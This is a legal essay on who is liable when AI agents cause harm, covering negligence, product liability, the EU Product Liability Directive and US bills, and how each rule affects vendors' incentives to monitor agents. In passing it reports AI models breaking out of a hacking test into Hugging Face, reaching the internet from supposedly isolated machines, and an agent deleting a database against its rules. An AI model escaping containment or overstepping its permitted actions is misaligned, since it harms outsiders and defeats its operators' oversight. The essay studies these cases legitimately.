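Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned about this sort of case, in which an agent does something a person could be prosecuted for, but current law might hold nobody liable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). His warning is convincing for crimes that require intent, but less convincing for civil claims, because negligence does not require anyone to have meant harm.

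### What a careful company would have done

If Hugging Face sued for negligence, OpenAI's published account would help show that OpenAI had not taken reasonable care. OpenAI was measuring its models' ability to hack, so it had reason to expect that they might try to hack their way out, and its staff had already seen some do so. It did not use a monitoring system that it used elsewhere. It later tested the safeguards of its public product and found that they could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

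OpenAI has reasonable answers to some of this. It removed safeguards to learn what the models could do without them, which is useful for regulators and customers to know. It had tested the barriers around the models, and the models got through by combining previously unknown flaws in another company's software. OpenAI also wrote that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it had since improved that monitoring with hindsight. The claim is therefore weaker evidence of what the system could have caught in July.

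Anthropic's lapse looks easier to prove, even though the known harm was smaller. A company doesn't need to foresee new kinds of attack to check whether a supposedly isolated machine can reach the internet. Anthropic itself said that measures such as live monitoring and careful checks of every internet connection could have prevented the incidents. American courts generally exclude later repairs as proof of negligence, but they may admit a company's description of what it had failed to do beforehand.

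Both companies could argue that other developers tested models in similar ways. Courts treat an industry's habits as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof of it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though most tugs lacked them. A court could likewise find that all developers should have watched their hacking tests as they ran, even if none did in early 2026.

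The type of loss may be the larger obstacle to a claim. Hugging Face presumably spent money on investigating, replacing credentials and rebuilding servers. These are mostly financial costs, so it could face the same bar on negligence claims as the supplier with the cancelled orders. A court could avoid that rule by treating the intrusion as damage to the servers or the data. Hugging Face may never sue, since its chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration.

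In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents will harm outsiders. Even if OpenAI had monitored every run and heeded every warning, it might still have missed an attack that exploited unknown flaws. Negligence law would then leave the loss with Hugging Face, which had even less chance of preventing the attack and gained nothing from the test.

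Vicarious liability would make OpenAI liable if one of its engineers carelessly approved the restart of the tests. But it would not apply if every person involved took reasonable care, because software cannot commit a wrong. Ayres and Balkin's objective standard would solve this problem, since a reasonable person would not break into another company to get the answers to a test.

A victim could also invoke the common-law rule of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Testing a powerful hacking model near an internet connection is somewhat similar, because it remains dangerous even when done with care. However, the rule mainly covers physical harm, so it would be hard to apply to stolen credentials.

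### Whether existing law is enough

Paul Ohm, the law professor who testified at the Senate hearing in September, is roughly right about which existing laws are adequate. He praised the common law as "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, and told senators that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ban on unfair and deceptive practices could support civil cases, according to Roll Call. But he thought hacking laws written for human perpetrators could fail for lack of intent.

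LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm therefore proposed amending the CFAA so that people could sue developers and deployers when an AI agent commits a cyberattack. Victims can already sue under the CFAA, as Amazon did, so the amendment would add little unless it also relaxed the intent requirement. Ohm would reserve strict liability for serious physical injury or death linked to such an attack. Hugging Face would still have to prove fault under that rule, because nobody was hurt.

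Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, is more confident in existing law. At an event in September he objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and said that when companies had claimed to lose control of a system, the logs later showed it following instructions. This partly fits Anthropic's exercises, where the models had instructions to break in somewhere. It fits the other incidents badly, because OpenAI had not told its models to attack Hugging Face and PocketOS had given its agent rules against what it did.

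Ferguson's legal point does not depend on that description. If an agent is only a tool, a company that runs one cannot blame it. He suggested the FTC could use its existing powers over companies that fail to disclose data breaches. The FTC can show that a practice was unfair without proving intent, which is the main difficulty under the CFAA. But the law the FTC enforces protects consumers and does not let victims sue, so it is better suited to disciplining OpenAI than to compensating Hugging Face.

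His earlier record also suggests some caution about holding vendors liable. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. He thought a provider of a product with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will break the law with it. Because that test is for a supplier with a customer, it would protect many vendors whose users misbehave but gives little guidance on a developer that runs the agent itself.

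### California and Congress

California's AB 316 already bars the argument, which Ferguson rejects, that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. So OpenAI could not defend a claim in a California court by arguing that its models acted on their own. A vendor would also find it harder to argue that nobody cancelled the orders in the cancelled-orders case.

AB 316 removes a defence but does not create a new claim. The victim must still prove every element of an existing claim, and the defendant may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or point to the fault of others. After PocketOS's loss, for example, all four companies could still argue about one another's mistakes. A defendant cannot use "our agent did it" as a defence, but may still say "none of us intended it", because that denies that the victim has proved the case. As a state law, AB 316 also cannot change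 the federal CFAA.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would amend the CFAA. The bill sets separate tests for operators and developers, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). An operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would face both if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards against it in place. The Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases.

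The developer test resembles negligence, but it carries criminal penalties and does not require proof that anyone intended a break-in. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its models could hack, because it was measuring how well they did it, so the dispute would be over its safeguards. The operator test requires actual knowledge. That makes sense for a customer who cannot inspect the model, but it would help little against a company that failed to check. OpenAI was both operator and developer, so a prosecutor would choose the test that is easier to meet.

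Many vendors do not fit clearly into either role. A vendor that licenses a model and runs the agent on its own servers might be an operator, a developer or both, and the difference between "knew" and "should have known" could decide the case. The bill would also not help PocketOS if a deletion made with a valid token does not count as hacking.

Hawley had first described a plan to make companies liable for reckless design, which is harder to prove than a lack of reasonable safeguards. His office announced the bill on 1 October, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Graham described the bill that day as introduced, but LaCasse wrote on 2 October that there were plans to introduce it, so it is unclear whether it had been formally introduced by then.

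Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act goes further and would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. Trahan released a draft on 7 October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The journalist Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act aims to make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

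Liability without fault resolves Hawthorne's question, because a victim would not have to identify the precaution that OpenAI missed. It suits a developer testing its own model, where nobody else chose to take the risk, but is harder to defend when others contributed to the harm. If PocketOS's clients could sue Anthropic without proving fault, Anthropic might have to pay for harm caused partly by a token that PocketOS had left within reach and backups that the cloud provider had stored in the wrong place. A fair version would let the developer recover a share of the damages from those companies.

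| Measure | Who is liable | What must be proved | Effect on a claim by Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | Nobody new | The elements of an existing claim | Blocks one defence; intent and care remain in dispute |
| Hawley–Murphy, operators | Company running the agent | Knowledge that it would recklessly cause hacking damage | Difficult, unless the May warnings are enough |
| Hawley–Murphy, developers | Company that built it | Poor safeguards, and actual or expected knowledge of its hacking ability | Depends on the safeguards |
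| CLAIM Act draft | Developer | Harm, but no lack of care | Strong, if the final text covers financial loss |

### The White House's reliance on lawsuits

The Trump administration would rather rely on the courts than on new rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new regulation. President Trump has added that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand.

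Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate." Taken literally, this describes Trahan's draft better than current law, under which a creator that took reasonable care may owe nothing. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for preventing their models from contributing to harm. To prosecute for hacking, the Justice Department would also have to meet the intent requirement that the Hawley–Murphy bill is meant to change.

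The administration has a good argument for waiting. Courts can examine each incident individually, using the logs, whereas a statute written in autumn 2026 might fit little beyond that summer's break-ins. But victims can sue only if they know what happened. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered noticed nothing until Anthropic called, and Philadelphia's police had a false witness statement in a spam folder for more than two months.

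On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It did not say what would happen to companies that fail to do so. At the September hearing Senator Ruben Gallego had complained that the industry is not required to report rogue models, 葉 reports. Without such a requirement, victims who don't detect a break-in depend on the company they might sue to tell them that they have a claim.

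## Product liability: the agent as a defective product

To win a product liability claim, a person hurt by a collapsing ladder must show that the ladder was defective, that the defect injured her, and that the company she is suing made or sold it. She doesn't have to show that the company did anything to her. The same kind of claim over an AI agent would avoid the disputes about who made a copy in *Cablevision*, who entered a website in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, and what OpenAI's staff intended when its models broke into Hugging Face. The vendor would be liable for putting a defective agent on the market, regardless of who chose the harmful step.

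However, product liability mainly protects people's bodies and belongings, and the supplier with the 300 cancelled orders lost only money.

### Three kinds of defect

The standard American summary of this area, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), distinguishes three kinds of defect:

- A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own intended design, like a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack. The maker is liable however careful it was.
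- A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe.
- A product has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving them out makes it not reasonably safe.

Manufacturing defects are rare in software because every copy is the same. But an agent given the same task twice may take different steps, so the supplier could argue that a task that went wrong was a manufacturing defect. That argument would spare the supplier from proposing a better design. A court would probably resist it, because a tendency to go wrong occasionally is part of the design that every customer receives.

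The failure-to-warn theory fits the supplier's case poorly. Vendors already warn users, though not suppliers, that agents make mistakes. A better warning would have helped only if it had led the firm to act differently, for example by giving the agent a login that could read orders but not change them. Frankfurt Kurnit expects claims that vendors failed to tell business customers about the legal and operational risks of letting agents work alone.

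### The design test applied to the cancelled orders

Frankfurt Kurnit also expects plaintiffs to call an agent defective if it did not require human approval for high-stakes actions. The supplier could propose that the agent list the orders and wait for the user to confirm before cancelling anything.

The supplier could easily show that this design is feasible, since Muse already asks for approval before sending an email or making a purchase. The risk was also foreseeable, because any agent that can change records may change the wrong ones. Causation depends on the wording of the approval prompt, because the firm might have approved a vague one such as "apply changes".

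A court would then compare the costs and benefits. Suppose that one task in 100,000 ends in an unwanted cancellation costing $40,000, an average of 40 cents per task. Suppose also that one task in 20 involves a cancellation, that a confirmation prompt takes ten seconds of a user's time, worth $36 an hour, and that users catch half of the mistakes. A prompt before each cancellation would then cost half a cent per task and save 20 cents, so the vendor could hardly justify leaving it out. A prompt before each of 50 clicks would cost $5 per task and save at most 40 cents, so no court should require it.

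These figures are invented, and the vendor would dispute any real ones. Its best argument would be that people who see many prompts stop reading them. The supplier could respond by proposing another alternative design, an agent that can only read data while it reconciles records. OpenAI already restricts its Dots in this way when they have no assigned task. This is probably the better design claim for reconciliation, because it doesn't depend on anyone reading prompts.

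California makes such a claim easier. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The plaintiff can instead show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second route would help a plaintiff suing an agent vendor, because the vendor has the test results and the logs.

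Weighing alternative designs looks much like deciding whether the vendor took reasonable care, so strict liability for design is less strict than the name suggests. The main differences are that the court examines the product instead of the vendor's conduct, and that a company that only sold the product can also be liable.

The supplier would not need to have bought the agent. California's highest court extended strict product liability to bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), after a car with an alleged defect hit another vehicle. But the supplier would face two other obstacles. The *Restatement* defines products mainly as tangible things, and includes other things only if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way to tangible ones. It also limits recovery to harm to people and property, and the financial losses that result from it.

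The supplier could argue that the agent damaged its order records. The vendor would reply that the database worked correctly when it recorded the 300 cancellations, and the vendor has the better argument. That argument would be weaker for a deleted database like the one at PocketOS, which looks more like damaged property.

### The state suits against OpenAI

Several states are already using design arguments against OpenAI, though over its chatbot rather than its agents. Florida sued on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* lists ten counts, including strict liability for design defect and for failure to warn. The state also alleges negligence and unfair and deceptive practices, so it could win without persuading a court that ChatGPT is a product. The Florida Attorney General's complaint also names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,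 and alleges that he personally directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. They filed separately but share counsel, and their complaints contain large identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it.

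Those allegations concern design, but the reported legal basis is state consumer protection law, which prohibits misleading customers about safety. A state suing for deception need not prove that a safer design was available. The eight states may still obtain a safer design, because they want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT works. OpenAI responds that it has added parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections.

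No court appears to have ruled on the design claims in any of these suits. The nearest ruling came in a private case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had been using the chatbot app Character.AI, died by suicide. A federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The judge also let a claim proceed against Google as the maker of a component, because Google had allegedly helped build its AI models into the app. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed either point.

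An agent that cancels orders should fall on the product side of that distinction more easily than a chatbot, since the complaint is not about ideas. The component theory could also reach a developer that licenses its model to a vendor. But these suits involve people harmed by a product they or their children used, and a court could hesitate to extend the reasoning to a stranger's business losses.

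### The EU's new directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable without fault when it is defective, including when it is an AI system. The directive will cover products put on the market from 9 December 2026, while the rules it replaces, from 1985, will continue to govern earlier ones. The original text set the start date a day later, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports an official correction.

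Under the directive, software counts as a product whether it is on the user's device or in the cloud. The Ninth Circuit's question of which machine contacted Amazon would therefore make no difference to a claim. Information is not a product, however, so an agent that only gives bad advice may fall outside the directive, while one that deletes files falls within it.

A manufacturer is any company that develops a product, has someone else develop it, or sells it under its own name. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that this includes a business that sells an agent under its own brand. If the underlying model made the agent defective, the vendor and the model's developer can each be liable for the whole loss. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an importer or authorised representative can be liable too. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial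 activity, but a vendor that builds such a model into a commercial agent is liable for the model's defects.

The old directive treated a manufacturer as losing control of a product at sale. Under the new one, a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. It therefore can't escape liability by proving the defect arose after the sale if the cause was its own software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. Under the preamble, a manufacturer also remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm.

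This kind of control is very different from the knowledge that makes a host liable. The encrypted version of Muse might help Meta deny knowledge, but Meta would still have control under the directive as long as it could update the software.

An update can also legally create a new product if it changes the original product's purpose or performance in an unforeseen way and makes it riskier. An agent that entered the European market in autumn 2026 would start under the old rules, but a big enough update in 2027 would probably bring it under the new ones and start a new ten-year period for claims.

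### Proving a defect in Europe

The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes each of these easier to prove. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. Courts must protect trade secrets, but they can require the manufacturer to present technical material in a form people can understand.

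A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. A missing activity log can count, if the law required one.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. Finally, if the technology is so complex that a claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, the claimant only has to show that it is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.

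Suppose a user asks an agent to sort her family photographs and it deletes them. She could argue that this was an obvious malfunction, and the vendor would have to rebut the presumption. The vendor could try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. This defence looks weak for an agent that makes a familiar kind of mistake. Finland excludes it altogether, according to Reed Smith.

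The vendor also couldn't reduce its liability by blaming a hacker who exploited a flaw in the agent, or by citing its terms of service. It could ask for a reduction if the user's carelessness contributed to the loss.

The directive only requires a defendant to disclose evidence that it has, so it would not have given the plaintiffs in *Mobley* the data they needed, which hundreds of Workday's customers held.

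### Why the supplier would recover nothing

Under the directive, only natural persons can claim for their own losses. It covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and loss of data that is not used for work. Claimants no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage, as they did under the old rules.

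| What the agent does | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a user's only copies of her family photographs | Yes | Private data |
| Turns off a user's heating in winter, so that a pipe bursts | Yes | Damage to property |
| Orders 100 boxes of paper instead of 10 | No | Purely financial loss |
| Rejects a job applicant because of race | No | Discrimination alone does not count |
| Posts a colleague's medical details | No, unless it causes a recognised illness | Data protection law applies instead |
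| Cancels the supplier's 300 orders | No | Company, business data and purely financial loss |

The supplier's claim would fail on every ground. Even if the supplier were a sole trader, and so a natural person, its order records would be business data and its $40,000 loss would be purely financial. Claims by Hugging Face and PocketOS would also fail, because both are companies. Jake Moffatt's claim would fail because he lost only money by relying on Air Canada's chatbot.

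The most likely harm from a shopping or banking agent is financial loss. JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give their login details to an agent will bear the resulting losses, and ActuIA notes that the directive would not help them.

These limits exist partly because one wrong order can cause losses all along a supply chain, and liability without fault for all of them could be enormous. By contrast, a manufacturer can roughly predict how many people a faulty heater will injure. Businesses can also insure themselves and negotiate contracts more easily than consumers can, but the supplier had no contract with the vendor. The directive leaves national laws on negligence and contracts in place, and the supplier would have to rely on those laws.

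### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The AI Liability Directive, a companion law that the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped the supplier more. It covered claims based on fault under national law. Businesses as well as individuals could have used it to claim for any kind of loss that national law covers. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The supplier would still have had to prove that the vendor was at fault.

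The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive it, as Stanciuc reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development, which would address break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. The AI Act is not much of a substitute, though, because it regulates how companies build and use AI but does not give an injured supplier a claim for damages.

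Many countries will also miss the deadline for the directive that did pass. By Reed Smith's count, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written it into national law by August. Twelve others had drafts, and the firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany has since adopted its law, published in the official gazette on 27 October, but Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December, as Januschewsky reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). A directive binds governments, so until a country writes it into national law, an injured person generally can't enforce it against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

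### The AI LEAD Act

The nearest American equivalent is the *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

Under the bill, a developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or selling it in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous". The last is strict liability. For careless design, the plaintiff must prove that a reasonable alternative design was available, unless the actual design was manifestly unreasonable. The bill does not clearly extend this requirement to the strict liability claim, so a court would have to decide whether a plaintiff could avoid it by choosing that claim. Representative Trahan's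 draft CLAIM Act would more clearly hold developers liable without fault.

The bill defines design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in the product. If an agent exploited a flaw in a supplier's portal, that behavior would therefore count as part of its design, and the vendor could not dismiss it as an accident.

Its definitions would also settle some arguments between vendors and users. Anyone who designs, codes, owns or substantially modifies an AI system is a developer, which would include most agent vendors even if they license the model. Anyone who uses or operates the system is a deployer, including the small firm that asked for a reconciliation. A deployer is liable only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it, or if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. If the supplier sued, the firm could usually get itself dismissed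 from the case as long as the vendor was solvent and within the court's reach.

The supplier couldn't bring that claim itself, though. The bill covers financial harm, and the heading of its main section mentions "harm to business or consumer". But only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general can sue, which excludes a supplier trading as a company. A sole trader who lost the same $40,000 could sue under the bill but would recover nothing under the European directive.

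Both the directive and the American bill restrict terms of service that limit liability. The directive voids any term that limits what the manufacturer owes an injured person, but leaves companies fairly free to divide the cost among themselves. The American bill also covers contracts between businesses, so a developer could not make a business customer waive its rights, give up a particular court or procedure, or accept an unreasonable limit on liability. That would threaten the arbitration clauses and damages caps common in vendors' terms. What counts as unreasonable is open to argument, though, and a court might well accept a cap that a large company had negotiated.

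### Amazon's warehouse and the vendor's server

*Bolger v. Amazon* (2020) concerned whether Amazon was only an intermediary in the sale of a physical product. Angela Bolger had bought a replacement laptop battery on Amazon's website from another company using the name E-Life. The battery exploded several months later and burned her badly. Amazon argued that it had only provided a marketplace and that E-Life was the seller.

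A California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a battery that Bolger bought on its site. Amazon had stored the battery in its warehouse, taken Bolger's payment and shipped the battery in Amazon packaging. The court found that Amazon was "pivotal in bringing the product here to the consumer," whether it was called a retailer, a distributor or a facilitator. The court also reasoned that Amazon could press its sellers to make goods safer and might be the only company in the chain that an injured customer could reach. Section 230 did not protect Amazon, because the claim concerned its own part in the sale.

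The US Consumer Product Safety Commission reached a similar conclusion in July 2024. It held that Amazon was legally a distributor of more than 400,000 items that other companies had sold through its warehouses, including carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound an alarm. Amazon was therefore responsible for recalling the items. It had claimed an exemption for logistics companies that "solely" receive, hold or transport goods, but the commission found that it did much more than that. Amazon sued in March 2025 to challenge the decision.

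Like Amazon, a vendor that runs agents on its own servers has custody of the thing that causes harm, can inspect and stop it, takes the customer's money, and may be the only company that a victim can find. The vendor's position is worse in one respect, because the agent does its harm while running on the vendor's machine, whereas the battery was already defective when it reached Amazon's warehouse and storing it did not make it explode.

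But handling the goods did not decide these cases by itself. In *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), another California court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a hoverboard that caught fire, although the seller had shipped it directly to the customer. The same year, the Texas Supreme Court ruled in *Amazon v. McMillan* that Amazon was not the seller of a remote control it had stored and delivered, because Amazon had never owned the product. Warehouses and delivery companies also handle dangerous goods without becoming their sellers. Similarly, a cloud provider that rents out machines and lets customers run whatever agents they like should remain a host, even though the harmful program runs on its equipment.

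The comparison with Amazon is unnecessary for most agent vendors. Amazon's case involved another company's battery, whereas OpenAI and Meta sell their own agents. If agents are products, both companies are manufacturers, whether the agent runs on their servers or on the user's laptop.

The Amazon cases are more useful when the vendor offers other companies' software alongside its own. Suppose one of the plugins that connect OpenAI's Dots to other apps is defective and deletes a user's photographs. Under *Bolger*, the user could argue that OpenAI had brought the plugin to her and collected her subscription fee. Under the narrower European directive, OpenAI would not be liable merely for making the connection technically possible or recommending the plugin, but it could be if it had authorised the plugin as a component or presented it as part of Dots.

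## How each classification changes a vendor's reasons to monitor and restrict agents

In *Bolger*, the court held Amazon liable partly because Amazon could press its sellers to make goods safer. A company that expects to pay for a harm has a reason to prevent it. An agent vendor can prevent harm by monitoring its agents and stopping them in time, or by restricting what they can do. The legal classification determines how much the vendor gains from either. Classifying vendors as intermediaries can discourage monitoring if their liability depends on what they know.

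### What monitoring is worth to a conduit, a host and an actor

The 300 cancelled orders cost the supplier $40,000. Suppose an agent causes a loss of this size once in every 10,000 runs, where a run is one task from start to finish. The expected loss is then $4 a run. Suppose also that the vendor can monitor a run for $1, by having a second program check each action before it takes effect, and that this prevents 75% of the harm. Monitoring then prevents $3 of expected harm for every $1 spent, so society is better off if the vendor does it.

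These figures are invented, but the logic doesn't depend on them. A vendor that cares only about money will monitor its agents if monitoring costs less than the liability payments it expects to avoid by doing so.

A conduit pays for none of the harm. Monitoring costs it $1 a run and saves it nothing, so it doesn't monitor.

A host pays only for harms that it knew about and failed to stop. Suppose monitoring detects 90% of the harms but prevents only 75%, because some cancellations go through before the host can react. The host is liable for the remaining 15% that it detected, which comes to 60 cents a run, and monitoring brings its total cost to $1.60. A host that doesn't monitor pays nothing because it never learns of the harms. The rule therefore penalizes the more careful company, much as *Stratton Oakmont* did before Congress overrode it.

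The host would choose to monitor instead if the law also made it liable for what it should have known. Not monitoring would then cost it 90% of $4, or $3.60 a run, which is much more than monitoring would cost. The EU's hosting exemption creates a much weaker form of this incentive, because a host can lose the exemption by ignoring obvious signs of illegality.

An actor under strict liability pays for the full $4 in harm if it doesn't monitor. If it does, it pays $1 for monitoring and $1 for the quarter of the harm that still happens.

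| Rule | Vendor's cost per run without monitoring | With monitoring | Does monitoring pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduit | $0 | $1.00 | No |
| Host, liable for what it knew | $0 | $1.60 | No |
| Host, liable for what it should have known | $3.60 | $1.60 | Yes |
| Actor, negligence | $4.00 | $1.00 | Yes |
| Actor, strict liability | $4.00 | $2.00 | Yes |
| Actor, strict liability capped at $10,000 | $1.00 | $1.25 | No |

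The negligence row assumes that courts treat monitoring as reasonable care, so a vendor that monitors owes nothing for the harms it misses.

Vendors also have reasons besides liability to monitor agents. Meta and OpenAI built checks into Muse and Dots before any court had settled who pays for an agent's mistakes, presumably because people would abandon an agent that emptied their bank accounts. But a vendor loses less business when its agent harms someone who isn't a customer, such as the supplier. The model therefore predicts vendors' behavior better for harms to third parties than for harms to users.

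### Caps and empty pockets

The last row of the table assumes a statute that limits liability to $10,000 per incident. A strictly liable vendor would then expect to pay $1 a run without monitoring and $1.25 with it, so it would switch the monitoring off, even though the supplier would still lose $40,000 per incident. On these figures, the cap has to exceed $13,333 for monitoring to save the vendor money.

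Weak enforcement has the same effect. If only one victim in four discovered what had happened, sued and won, the vendor's figures would again be $1 and $1.25. This is a realistic worry, because two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into didn't notice until Anthropic told them.

A vendor can also have too little money to pay for the harm its agents cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that limited assets work like a cap on liability. A company with $30,000 treats a $100,000 accident like a $30,000 one, because it can't lose more than it has. In his model, a strictly liable company with very few assets takes no care, and above that level, care rises with wealth.

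Shavell also found that the problem is less serious under negligence, because a careful company escapes liability completely, whereas under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely. Suppose a start-up has $12,000 to lose. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $1.20 a run without monitoring and $1.30 with it, so it doesn't monitor. Under negligence, it expects to pay $1.20 without monitoring and $1 with it, so it monitors. The same arithmetic applies to a start-up with $12 million whose agent causes a $40 million loss once in 10 million runs.

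Strict liability has the different advantage of making vendors drop tasks that aren't worth the risk. If a monitored run costs society $1 in monitoring and $1 in harm that the monitoring misses, a vendor under negligence pays only for the monitoring, so it will offer a task that is worth $1.50 to users. A strictly liable vendor pays for both, so it would have to charge at least $2 and would find no buyers. Strict liability therefore gives a solvent vendor better reasons to restrict its agents, but negligence is more likely to make a vendor with few assets monitor them.

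### Leaving the bill with the user

If the law treats the vendor as a conduit, the supplier can sue only the firm that asked for the reconciliation. This need not greatly reduce safety. If the firm had to pay the $40,000 itself, it would pay up to $3 a run for monitoring that costs the vendor $1, so the vendor would have a good reason to sell it.

Lichtman and Posner (2004) argue in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* that internet providers should bear some responsibility for viruses that their subscribers create or spread. They first use the example of a delivery driver to show when bargains over liability work. If victims can easily identify the driver and he can afford to pay for his accidents, it hardly matters whether the law holds him or his employer liable. The two will agree on whatever inspections are worth their cost, and his wages will reflect who bears the risk.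 If he can't pay, the employer will be tempted to leave the liability with him, because victims can recover only what he has.

The small firm is in the driver's position. With only $10,000 to lose, it gains 75 cents a run from monitoring, so it won't pay $1 for it. It also has trouble judging what it would be buying. Gabison and Xian point out that users may have trouble finding an agent's defects and may be unable to change how it works even if they find them. They link this to a long-standing principle in law and economics that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost, which supports making the provider pay.

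Vendors can fairly reply that a provider can't foresee every way customers will use its agent, so it faces a risk it can't measure. Gabison and Xian make the same point and suggest that providers and customers divide the risk by contract, but only after courts and legislators have clarified who is liable by default. Until then, neither side knows what it is bargaining over.

When bargaining fails, Lichtman and Posner would consider liability for a company that is well placed to detect or deter the harm, or whose business unavoidably produces it. A cloud agent's vendor meets both conditions, but they don't think these are enough to justify liability. A telephone company could reduce crank calls by studying calling patterns, but they wouldn't hold it liable for the calls, because the monitoring would invade privacy and interfere with too many legitimate calls.

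Liability of this kind is often called gatekeeper liability. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) examines when the law should penalise parties who are "not the primary authors or beneficiaries of misconduct" but might be able to prevent it, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud. A vendor is a gatekeeper when a user sets out to cheat someone with an agent. The cancelled orders are different because the firm did nothing dishonest and the vendor's own system chose the harmful step. The vendor therefore has a weaker claim to be a bystander than an accountant with a dishonest client.

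### Runs that the checker blocks by mistake

Monitoring also stops some harmless tasks. Suppose the checker wrongly blocks one run in 100, and each blocked run costs the user $50 in lost time and missed deadlines. That adds 50 cents a run, raising the total cost of monitoring to society from $1 to $1.50, which is still less than the $3 of harm it prevents. If the checker wrongly blocks one run in 20, the added cost is $2.50 and the total is $3.50, which is more than the harm prevented.

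A strictly liable vendor might monitor anyway. If a wrongly blocked run costs the vendor only $10 in refunds and lost business, wrongful blocks cost it an average of 50 cents per run, and users bear the other $2. The vendor then pays a total of $2.50 per run with the checker and $4 without it. Courts and scholars have raised the same concern about internet providers since *Zeran*, arguing that a company that keeps little of the benefit of an activity will ban too much of it.

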